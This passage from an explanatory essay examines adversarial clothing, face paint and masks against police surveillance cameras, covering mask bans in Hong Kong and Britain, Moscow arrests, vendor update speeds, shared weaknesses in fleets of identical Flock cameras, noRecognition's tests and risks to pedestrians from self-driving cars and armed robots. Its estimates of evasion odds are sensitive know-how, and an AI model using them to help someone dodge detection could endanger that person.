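With *q* at 20%, the wearer has an 80% chance of escaping the first search but only a 33% chance of escaping all of the first five. Real models are not independent, and a weakness shared by several would improve the wearer's odds of escaping all five. But *q* probably rises as models get better, and the wearer can't go back and change the pattern.

An opaque mask stays effective longer than an adversarial sticker or painted chevron, because later models can still use only the uncovered part of the face. A sticker or chevron leaves most of the face visible, so a model trained to ignore the pattern can use the rest.

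How long police keep footage matters as much as how fast software improves. British Transport Police delete ordinary video within 31 days, and a force that replaces its software every four years is unlikely to install a new model in that time. The danger comes from footage that somebody saves, such as a clip an investigator keeps as evidence. Russian case files also contained pictures from Telegram, YouTube and personal social media pages, where they can stay for years.

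### Mask bans and their course through the courts

Governments can also ban the disguise, which spares the police any change to their software. Hong Kong did so during the protests that had begun in June 2019. Its chief executive, Carrie Lam, used a colonial-era emergency law on 4 October to ban face coverings that prevent identification at public gatherings, and the ban took effect at midnight. The Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Kwok Wing Hang and Others v Chief Executive in Council and Another* (2020), the government's own summary of the case, sets out what followed:

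- **18 November 2019:** the Court of First Instance ruled that the ban was unconstitutional, about six weeks after it began.
- **9 April 2020:** the Court of Appeal restored the ban for unauthorised assemblies, but not for lawful meetings and marches.
- **21 December 2020:** the Court of Final Appeal upheld it for all of these gatherings.

The lower courts also struck down the police power to make people remove their masks, and the government did not appeal that point. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that in December 2019 the Court of Appeal refused to revive the ban while it considered the case, so police could not enforce it in the meantime. The ban probably had little effect even before that. DW's *Hong Kong's top court upholds mask ban* calls it "largely symbolic" because many demonstrators refused to comply.

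The government argued that anonymity emboldens people to break the law and that bare faces help police to find those who do. The final court agreed and treated the ban as a relatively minor restriction, since people can protest peacefully without a mask. The challengers objected that a mask can be a form of expression or protect privacy, and that peaceful people have legitimate reasons to want anonymity. Their objection is stronger where police search recordings afterwards, because police can then identify people who marched lawfully with bare faces and visit them at home. The court accepted that wanting anonymity can be legitimate, but gave more weight to public order at a time of serious violence.

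The UK Parliament moved more slowly. The government's bill, introduced on 25 February 2025, became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025*. The provisions on face coverings came into force in England and Wales on 29 June, Byline Times (2026) reported. They make it an offence to wear or use an item that conceals identity in an area designated by a police inspector or more senior officer. The officer must reasonably believe that a protest is taking place or may take place, that offences are likely or have occurred, and that the designation would help to prevent or control them. The penalty is up to a month in prison, a fine of up to £1,000, or both.

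Police could already order people in certain areas to remove a face covering. The new offence closes what the government calls a loophole, which let protesters obey an officer and then put the mask back on elsewhere, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). People who cover their faces for health, religious or work reasons are exempt. The civil liberties group Liberty objects that this exemption works as a defence, so police may arrest a woman in a niqab or a clinically vulnerable man in a medical mask before hearing the reason. Liberty's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also lists protection from police surveillance and from doxxing (the hostile publication of personal details) among the reasons people cover their faces.

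Liberty's guide says a designation lasts up to 24 hours, while the government's gives a maximum of 48. Both would be right if an officer can extend the first 24 hours once. Neither guide mentions face paint or patterned clothes. A coat that makes a person detector miss its wearer but leaves the face bare doesn't hide the wearer's identity from an officer, so the offence may not cover it. Courts would have to decide whether full face paint counts as an "item".

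In the United States, mostly states and counties have made the rules on masks, both repealing bans and passing new ones. New York State repealed a nineteenth-century mask ban in 2020, during the pandemic. In August 2024 Nassau County, also in New York, passed a new ban with a penalty of up to a year in jail. It exempts masks worn for health or religious reasons, much as the British offence does.

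### Arrests over lasers and face paint

Two months before Hong Kong's mask ban, police used existing law to arrest the student leader Keith Fong over his ten laser pointers, which they treated as offensive weapons. Such arrests are easier to justify than a mask ban because a laser beam can injure an eye. The 2019 news reports cover arrests but not convictions, so they show how police used the law but not whether judges agreed that carrying a pointer was a crime.

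The Moscow arrests over face paint came faster than any technical response. On 9 February 2020, a group called Follow gathered outside Russia's presidential administration to paint their faces against the city's recognition cameras. Police detained them in less than 20 minutes, RFE/RL (2020) reported, and the organisers cancelled a lecture that afternoon on applying the paint. An organiser wrote from a police car that officers had taken everyone away while they were painting their faces. The Moscow Times' *Activists Protest Facial Recognition in Moscow* (2020) places the arrests a few minutes into the march. The Associated Press story in TRT World says only that the arrests reportedly happened.

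None of these accounts gives a charge or a court outcome, so it is unclear whether the paint itself was an offence or police were breaking up an unapproved protest. Officers could spot the coloured shapes on people's faces without a camera. No one tested whether the paint would have worked against the city's software.

Two Russian activists, Alena Popova and Vladimir Milov, asked a Moscow court to ban face recognition at protests, but lost on 3 March 2020, according to Reuters' *Russian Court Rules in Favor of Facial Recognition Over Privacy Claims* (2020). The city then had more than 105,000 cameras with the technology. By early 2021, protesters said police were using it to stop people before they reached a rally, according to Reuters' *'Face control': Russian police go digital against protesters* (2021).

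The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023, in *Glukhin v. Russia*, that Russian authorities had no justification for using face recognition to identify, locate and arrest a protester. The court relied on that decision in *Grabetskaya and Others v. Russia* (2025). But Russia stopped being bound by the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the court can rule only on events before that date.

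### How the response times compare

The intervals below start and end at different kinds of event, so they give only a rough order.

| Response | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow police against face paint | gathering to detention, February 2020 | under 20 minutes |
| Moscow police using rally footage | rally to more than 100 detentions, April 2021 | about a week |
| UK police changing a threshold | stricter setting to its reversal, autumn 2024 | about a month |
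| Hanwang adapting to masks | start of work to first sales, early 2020 | about a month |
| Hong Kong's mask ban | first protests to ban, 2019 | about 4 months |
| Britain's mask offence | bill to enforcement, 2025 to 2026 | 16 months |
| UK police replacing their face search | 2021 upgrade to December 2025 | about 4 years, not yet replaced |
| New South Wales Police updating theirs | licence to abandonment, 2011 to 2025 | 14 years without an update |

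Officers on the street and investigators with recordings responded fastest, and neither needed a new model. The two vendor and police software projects at the bottom show that fast retraining may matter little if the customer doesn't install the retrained model. Both projects involved central databases, where one installation changes the search for every user. Cameras that run the model on their own chips could take longer to update, unless the vendor can do it remotely.

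Every interval in the table also begins after somebody knew about the problem or had decided to act, so none includes the time a successful disguise goes unnoticed. Hanwang and NEC gave dates for their mask products but did not say when police cameras received them. No vendor discussed here has even published the date it learned that an adversarial clothing or makeup pattern worked against its product.

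## Whether one pattern could defeat a whole fleet of identical cameras

Police forces and companies often install many cameras of one type. These cameras run the same model and receive the same updates, so a weakness in one exists in all of them. A printed pattern that exploits this weakness may cause a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes every camera fail in the same way.

### What identical cameras share

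In a fleet of identical cameras, an attacker who obtains the software from one can compute the pattern on the real detector, so a pattern developed on a substitute model no longer has to work on a different one. Identical hardware also removes the differences in image processing that Wei, Wang and colleagues blamed for unstable patterns.

Attackers can obtain a camera. In September 2026, TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reported that a group calling itself stegan0gram had taken down a roadside camera and copied its storage. The camera came from Flock Safety, an American company whose devices read licence plates for police. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted, so stealing a camera does not necessarily expose its model. The readable data showed that the camera chose and cropped useful pictures itself, while Flock's servers appeared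 to read the plates and identify the vehicles. An attacker with the camera's software would therefore have only the part of the system that selects and crops pictures. That could be enough to avoid detection, because the servers only process pictures that the camera sends.

Even identical cameras are installed at different heights and angles, and people pass them at different distances. These differences, along with lighting, change how well a pattern works. A person near the edge of the frame may also be distorted or partly out of view. Some sites also use a different lens or add a thermal camera.

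A fleet may become less uniform as it grows. According to Bitdefender, Flock had proposed using 350,000 dashboard cameras in Uber and Lyft cars to scan vehicles. These cameras would view streets from a lower height and constantly changing angles, even if Flock ran the same detector on their pictures.

### From one frame to a whole route

A pattern that usually works in a single frame can still fail over a whole walk past one camera. The Tsinghua team's printed clothes, for example, succeeded in 96.09% of frames against an undefended detector and 64.84% against an adversarially trained one. If 25 frames were independent trials, the wearer's chances of escaping all of them would be

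0.9609²⁵ ≈ 37% and 0.6484²⁵ ≈ 0.002%

Real frames resemble their neighbours, so failures come in clusters and more walks have no failure at all.

The walking outfit by Zhou and colleagues allows a rough correction. It hid its wearer in 86.2% of frames and throughout 39.6% of the three-second videos, close to the 41% expected from six independent frames (0.862⁶). The version they optimised frame by frame had rates of 71.3% and 4.2%, equivalent to about nine independent frames. If the Tsinghua clothes behaved similarly, the wearer's chance of passing one camera unseen would be 70% to 79% at a per-frame rate of 96.09%, and 2% to 7% at 64.84%. These are only estimates because the outfits, cameras and detectors differ, but they are more realistic than 37% and 0.002%.

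A route past several cameras raises the same problem again. Suppose a coat gets its wearer past any one camera 90% of the time. If ten cameras fail independently, the chance of passing all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the only uncertainty is whether the coat fools the model that all ten share, the chance is 90%. Most real fleets would fall somewhere in between, which a simple formula can describe:

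chance of passing *n* cameras = *m* × *c*^*n*

Here *m* is the chance that the pattern works on the shared model, and *c* is the chance that, if it does, it also works at a given camera's distance, light and angle. The chance of passing any one camera is *m* × *c*, which is 90% in every row below.

| Cause of the failures | *m* | *c* | Ten cameras | A hundred cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local conditions only | 100% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
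| Half model, half local conditions | 95% | 94.7% | 55% | 0.4% |
| Almost entirely the model | 91% | 98.9% | 81% | 30% |
| The model only | 90% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The fourth row shows the operator's worst case. If the ten cameras' failures are independent, at least one camera detects the wearer 65% of the time. If the failures have a fully shared cause, this falls to 10%, the same as with a single camera.

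But small local differences add up over a long route. In the third row, only about one pass in a hundred fails because of conditions at the camera, yet the wearer has a 30% chance of getting past a hundred cameras. A pattern could defeat most of the cameras in a city on any given day and still fail to hide one person's whole journey.

The formula also shows what an attacker can learn by testing a pattern on one camera, although a person on the street normally has no chance to do this. A successful test removes all doubt about the other cameras in the fourth row but gives no information about them in the first.

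### What noRecognition tested

The clothing project noRecognition comes closest to a public field test of the fleet argument. Its founder, Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional from Kansas City, presented it in August 2026 at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports 31.7 million digital tests behind the project, or about one per second over the year the work took. That number shows how long the search was but not how well the resulting patterns work.

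Reports disagree about what the search achieved. The same article says the clothes are supposed to have patterns "good enough to scramble 11 computer vision models", which suggests that each garment fools all eleven. A Hebrew article, Srugim's *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, instead quotes Swearingen as saying that his pattern-making software fooled all eleven. But according to Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, the project admits that no single pattern reliably fools them all.

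"I have beat every model I have tested," Swearingen told Fast Company, but he added that he was still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once. His software can make a pattern that beats any one of the eleven models, but a shirt carries only one pattern. This fits the general finding that patterns work less well on models they weren't made for.

Even a pattern that beats a model can fail some of the time. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that the best result against a detector taken from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 trials, or 61.7%. The best result against the public detector YOLOv5 was 90%. In both cases, the project had full access to the model and simulated the printing and filming on a computer.

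The 61.7% matters most for the fleet argument because the attacker had the detector from a camera in use and did not need a surrogate. The detector still found the person in more than a third of the trials. With the same six to nine independent frames as before, the chance of passing one such camera undetected would be between 1% and 6%. The low detection threshold of 0.25 made evasion harder than a threshold of 0.5 would have, but real cloth and light usually weaken a pattern.

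The project does use a sensible control. According to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an enthusiastic hobbyist blog that uses the project's other name, the project compares each pattern with a plain black garment that covers the same area and subtracts the black garment's success rate from the pattern's, so that covering alone does not count as success. The blog also says the project tests patterns on people who did not appear in the search. But the blog gives no score for the black garment against the real camera's detector, so the pattern's own contribution to the 61.7% remains unknown.

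The blog lists the eleven models as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. Some are closely related, since two of the person detectors are versions of YOLOv5 and two of the face detectors appear to be versions of the same older design. A single garment would also have difficulty defeating all three kinds of model, because a shirt leaves the face bare. The project's neck gaiter, which can cover part of the face, has a better chance against face recognition, but some of that effect would come from covering the face, whatever the pattern.

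None of the models on the blog's list is a licence plate reader, but Assodigitale reports that the project's results page lists Flock plate readers, Axon body cameras and cameras that use the face search service Clearview AI among its targets. Srugim describes the eleven models as open-source and says some are similar to those in such products. If that is right, the digital tests show success against public models rather than the products themselves. For example, fooling the public model ArcFace would not show that a pattern also fools Clearview's private model.

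### The wrapped car

Swearingen's first public test used a car instead of a shirt. On 7 August, with help from the car channel Donut Media, he drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in one of his patterns past a Flock camera. According to the project, the camera recorded the car on video but produced no alert. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, as TechSpot reported. Bitdefender noted that the number plate stayed uncovered because obscuring it is illegal.

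Donut Media's video, released in September, makes the result look much narrower. According to Carscoops (2026), the camera was more than 90% confident that the bare Yaris was a vehicle. It still detected the car after the team wrapped the body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows.

Covering the windows adds more pattern but also hides some of the most recognisable parts of a car, so a plain grey wrap over the same surfaces might have lowered the camera's confidence too. Carscoops doesn't mention a test with a plain wrap. Swearingen uses this control in his digital tests, and it is just as necessary in the car test.

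According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if it is at least 75% sure that it has found a vehicle. The wrap therefore had to lower the score from a little over 90% to below 75%. A score of 70% would be a success against this camera but a clear detection at the 25% threshold that the project used for people. The coverage does not include confirmation of the 75% figure from Flock.

One successful pass is also weak evidence that other passes will succeed. The stolen Flock camera took about 28 images of a typical vehicle and more than 100 of some. If the pattern worked on 90% of images and each result were independent, the car would have only a 5% chance of escaping detection in all 28. The chance is higher if the images are similar, but nobody has published how often the wrapped Yaris passed undetected, at what speeds or in what weather.

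Donut Media took part in the test, and no independent party appears to have checked the result. Centrum.cz reported in August that the only public evidence was one test on one camera, with no outside audit or raw camera logs. The September video adds visible confidence scores but comes from the same team. Cybercrime Magazine's *Project Blocks Cameras, Allows People To Escape Detection And Surveillance* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report, says Swearingen can produce patterns on demand that hide people and vehicles from some of the most common cameras. The published evidence is limited to one camera and one car with covered windows for vehicles, and to digital results for people.

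Cameras can also detect a car by its plate. Max Harari, another researcher, is working on a patterned frame around the plate that is meant to prevent software from finding it while people can still read it, The Blaze reported. The frame targets a different detector from the one that finds vehicles, so a fleet of cameras running both has two chances to detect the same car.

### Clothing on sale

Several brands sell clothes meant to defeat surveillance software, usually with less evidence than noRecognition offers. The Italian company Cap_able makes colourful knitwear. According to The Record's *Facial recognition’s latest foe*, its founder, Rachele Didero, wants to create a blind spot in face recognition systems. Assodigitale says the collection is instead meant to make software classify the wearer as a dog, zebra or giraffe.

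If a system labeled the wearer's body as an animal, object detection would have failed, but face recognition would be unaffected. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that NtechLab, a Russian maker of face recognition software, responded to Cap_able's claims by saying that its own software works anyway. NtechLab has an obvious interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible for any system that starts from the face.

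The artist Simon Weckert makes a more modest claim for the shirt he sells. In his demonstration, an open-source YOLO detector marks everyone in a square as a person except the wearer. He makes no claim about government systems, because outsiders cannot test them. His design draws on published research, including the Tsinghua clothes and the walking outfit, but his shirt may not match the success rates in those studies. Each rate applies to a particular pattern, print and detector, and often to an outfit that includes trousers or a hat.

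In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is "mostly security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. An expert quoted in the post agrees that nobody has properly tested these products, but still values them as a visible sign of resistance. They can serve that purpose whether or not the pattern works, but a buyer may mistake a political statement for protection and go somewhere she would otherwise have avoided.

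noRecognition sells each item in a run of 50, with a different pattern for every buyer, and keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that vendors cannot train on them. This makes retraining against any one pattern less useful. It also makes the clothes harder to assess, because a test of one shirt says little about the next. A buyer would need to know the average success rate over many newly made patterns, printed on cloth, along with the worst result among them.

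### One flaw and one update

Flock's network is an example of how many cameras a shared flaw could affect. According to Centrum.cz, the company's official materials put its cameras in more than 5,000 communities and with 4,500 police agencies. Estimates of the camera count range from "tens of thousands" in The New Republic's *Hacked Data Shows What Flock Cameras Really Record* to more than 100,000 in The Blaze. Flock wrote in February 2026 that its network processed over 20 billion vehicle reads a month in 49 states, according to Jalopnik's *Here's The Unimaginably Huge Number Of Pictures Taken By Flock Cameras* (2026).

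These figures are hard to reconcile. The stolen camera recorded 50,200 vehicles in about 21 days, or roughly 72,000 a month. At that rate, 20 billion reads would take about 280,000 cameras. Perhaps the stolen camera stood on a quiet road, or Flock counts some vehicles more than once. Flock's network is plausibly a homogeneous fleet, but none of these accounts establishes that every unit runs the same version of the software.

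Agencies also share what the cameras collect. More than 2,000 of them can use the cameras in Alpharetta, a Georgia city of about 67,000 people, The New Republic reported. A flaw in Alpharetta's detector would leave the same gap in all of those agencies' records, though they would also all have access to any single successful detection.

Uniformity helps the vendor once somebody has found the flaw. A rough measure of the damage is

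exposure = vulnerable cameras × days until the repair reaches them

If 100,000 identical cameras stay vulnerable to a pattern for 60 days, the exposure is 6 million camera-days. If the cameras instead run ten different models, with 10,000 cameras on each, and the pattern fools only one model, the repair would have to take 600 days to reach the same exposure. The mixed fleet therefore does better unless its repairs take at least ten times as long. Repair times can differ that much, since some vendors adapted to masks in weeks while British police used one version of their face search for years.

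Using several different models has other drawbacks. Ten models must each be tested and updated, and some may be less accurate than the best one. A pattern that transfers well could also fool several at once. But a uniform fleet is a more attractive target for an attacker, because one successful pattern works in thousands of communities.

A vendor with a remote connection could update every camera the same day without a new model by lowering the threshold, although the cameras would then save more mistakes. The plate detector on the stolen camera had already mistaken bumper stickers for plates, and in one case an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's bag.

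Whether Flock could retrain and update all its cameras quickly is unknown. Srugim points out that updating millions of cameras worldwide would be difficult and expensive. Flock's devices send their pictures over a mobile connection, which could presumably also carry updates to them. But the stolen unit's logs contained tens of thousands of errors, crashes and reboots, so a remote update may reach some units late. An update can also introduce a new weakness, which spreads across the fleet as quickly as the repair.

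### How many people would have to wear it

One person needs only one working garment to pass a camera, but making the fleet's data unreliable takes far more people. If 50 people in a march of 10,000 wore patterned clothes that hid them in 65% of frames, the software's count in any frame would fall by about 32, or a third of one percent. Fifty garments is one full run of a noRecognition item. Lowering the count by a tenth would take about 1,540 wearers.

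So many bright prints would be as obvious as masks were in 2020 and would give the vendor plenty of photographs to train on.

Police could also use the pattern to identify its wearer. They have used Flock's search at least hundreds of times to look for people by description, such as "person wearing orange vest and construction hat", according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. They could just as easily search for a person in a black-and-white geometric hoodie. The search can find only pictures that the system has kept, but the system will have one if the pattern fails even once.

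If only one woman in the city owns the hoodie, every such picture is probably of her. A print worn by 1,000 people narrows the search only to those 1,000, though ordinary clothing might hide the wearer at least as well. noRecognition sells individual patterns, so its buyers lose this protection. The wrapped Yaris has the same problem, because Flock's software already records a vehicle's colour, damage and modifications, and few cars have their windows covered in a printed pattern.

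"You're still on video; you're still recorded," Swearingen says in Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026), but the system would not log that a particular person walked by at a particular time. This is a reasonable aim against automatic logging of everyone who passes, but it offers much less to someone investigators are already looking for.

### When a machine has to avoid people

Hiding from a machine can help or endanger the wearer, depending on what the machine does when it detects nobody. A street camera does nothing, which is what the wearer wants, but a vehicle that brakes for pedestrians keeps driving and could hit the wearer.

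In a comment on Schneier's (2019) blog post *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras with Patchwork Color Printout*, about a printed pattern that hid people from cameras, a reader wrote that a car might run over someone wearing the pattern because it could not detect them. The comment is not evidence that this has happened, and none of the studies or news reports discussed here describes such an accident. But it would involve the same failure of detection that the wearer relies on to avoid surveillance.

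The danger depends on the distance at which the pattern works. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 14 m per second and needs roughly 14 m to stop once it brakes hard on a dry road. A pattern that hides a pedestrian from 30 m down to 10 m would therefore leave the car too little room to stop, but one that works only within 9 m would matter little if the car had already detected her at 30 m and kept track of her. Most printed patterns become less effective with distance, which reduces the danger, though a sharper camera extends their range.

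The wearer benefits when ten identical cameras all miss her for the same reason, but this common-mode failure can also endanger her on the road. If one car of a certain type fails to detect her, the next one of that type probably will too. This can happen even if she isn't trying to fool cars, because someone who wears an adversarial shirt to a protest also crosses streets on the way home, often in the dark.

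Bystanders face some of the risk, because a car that detects a pedestrian late may swerve into someone else. The wrapped Yaris endangered people more directly, since its covered windows blocked the driver's view. If the wrap also worked against the vehicle detectors in other cars, their automatic brakes might not respond to the Yaris.

A vehicle's designers can prevent much of this harm without making surveillance easier. A car that uses radar or laser distance measurements to brake for any solid object in its path doesn't need its camera to label that object as a person, and a printed pattern barely affects those measurements. The danger is greatest for machines that rely on cameras alone and treat anything without a label as empty road.

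The difference between the two kinds of rule matters more when the machines are armed. One robot might fire only at what it detects as a person, while another fires at vehicles unless it detects a civilian nearby. A pattern that hides its wearer may protect her from the first robot, but it also stops the second from holding fire when she is near a vehicle. She can't tell from the street which rule a machine follows, and one machine could use both.

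One argument for such patterns is that they could act as a check on automated coercion. A government normally needs people to carry out its orders, and soldiers and police officers can refuse to act against a crowd. Machines cannot refuse, but if ordinary people can make them fail, the government has to keep relying on people who might. The check is stronger when the machines are identical, because one discovery would work against the whole fleet. Weckert asks how far people should trust systems that outsiders cannot test and a piece of fabric can defeat. Swearingen, who once stayed away from a protest because he feared being tracked, thinks people should be able to opt out.

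Critics point out that anyone can get the same shirt. Srugim mentions criminals and hostile groups who want to enter sensitive sites unnoticed. A government could also respond by lowering the detection threshold, or by setting armed robots to treat every moving object in a closed area as a target. People in ordinary clothes would then be in more danger than before, and the pattern would no longer protect its wearer.

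The measured success rates make the protective use especially risky. A pattern that works in 64.84% of frames still leaves the wearer detected in about one frame out of three. With a street camera, that may put her in a database, but an armed machine might need only one of those frames to fire. Relying on a pattern against such a machine would be reasonable only if it worked in practically every frame, at every distance, and on a model that the machine's owner can change overnight, and no published test of adversarial clothing comes close to showing that.
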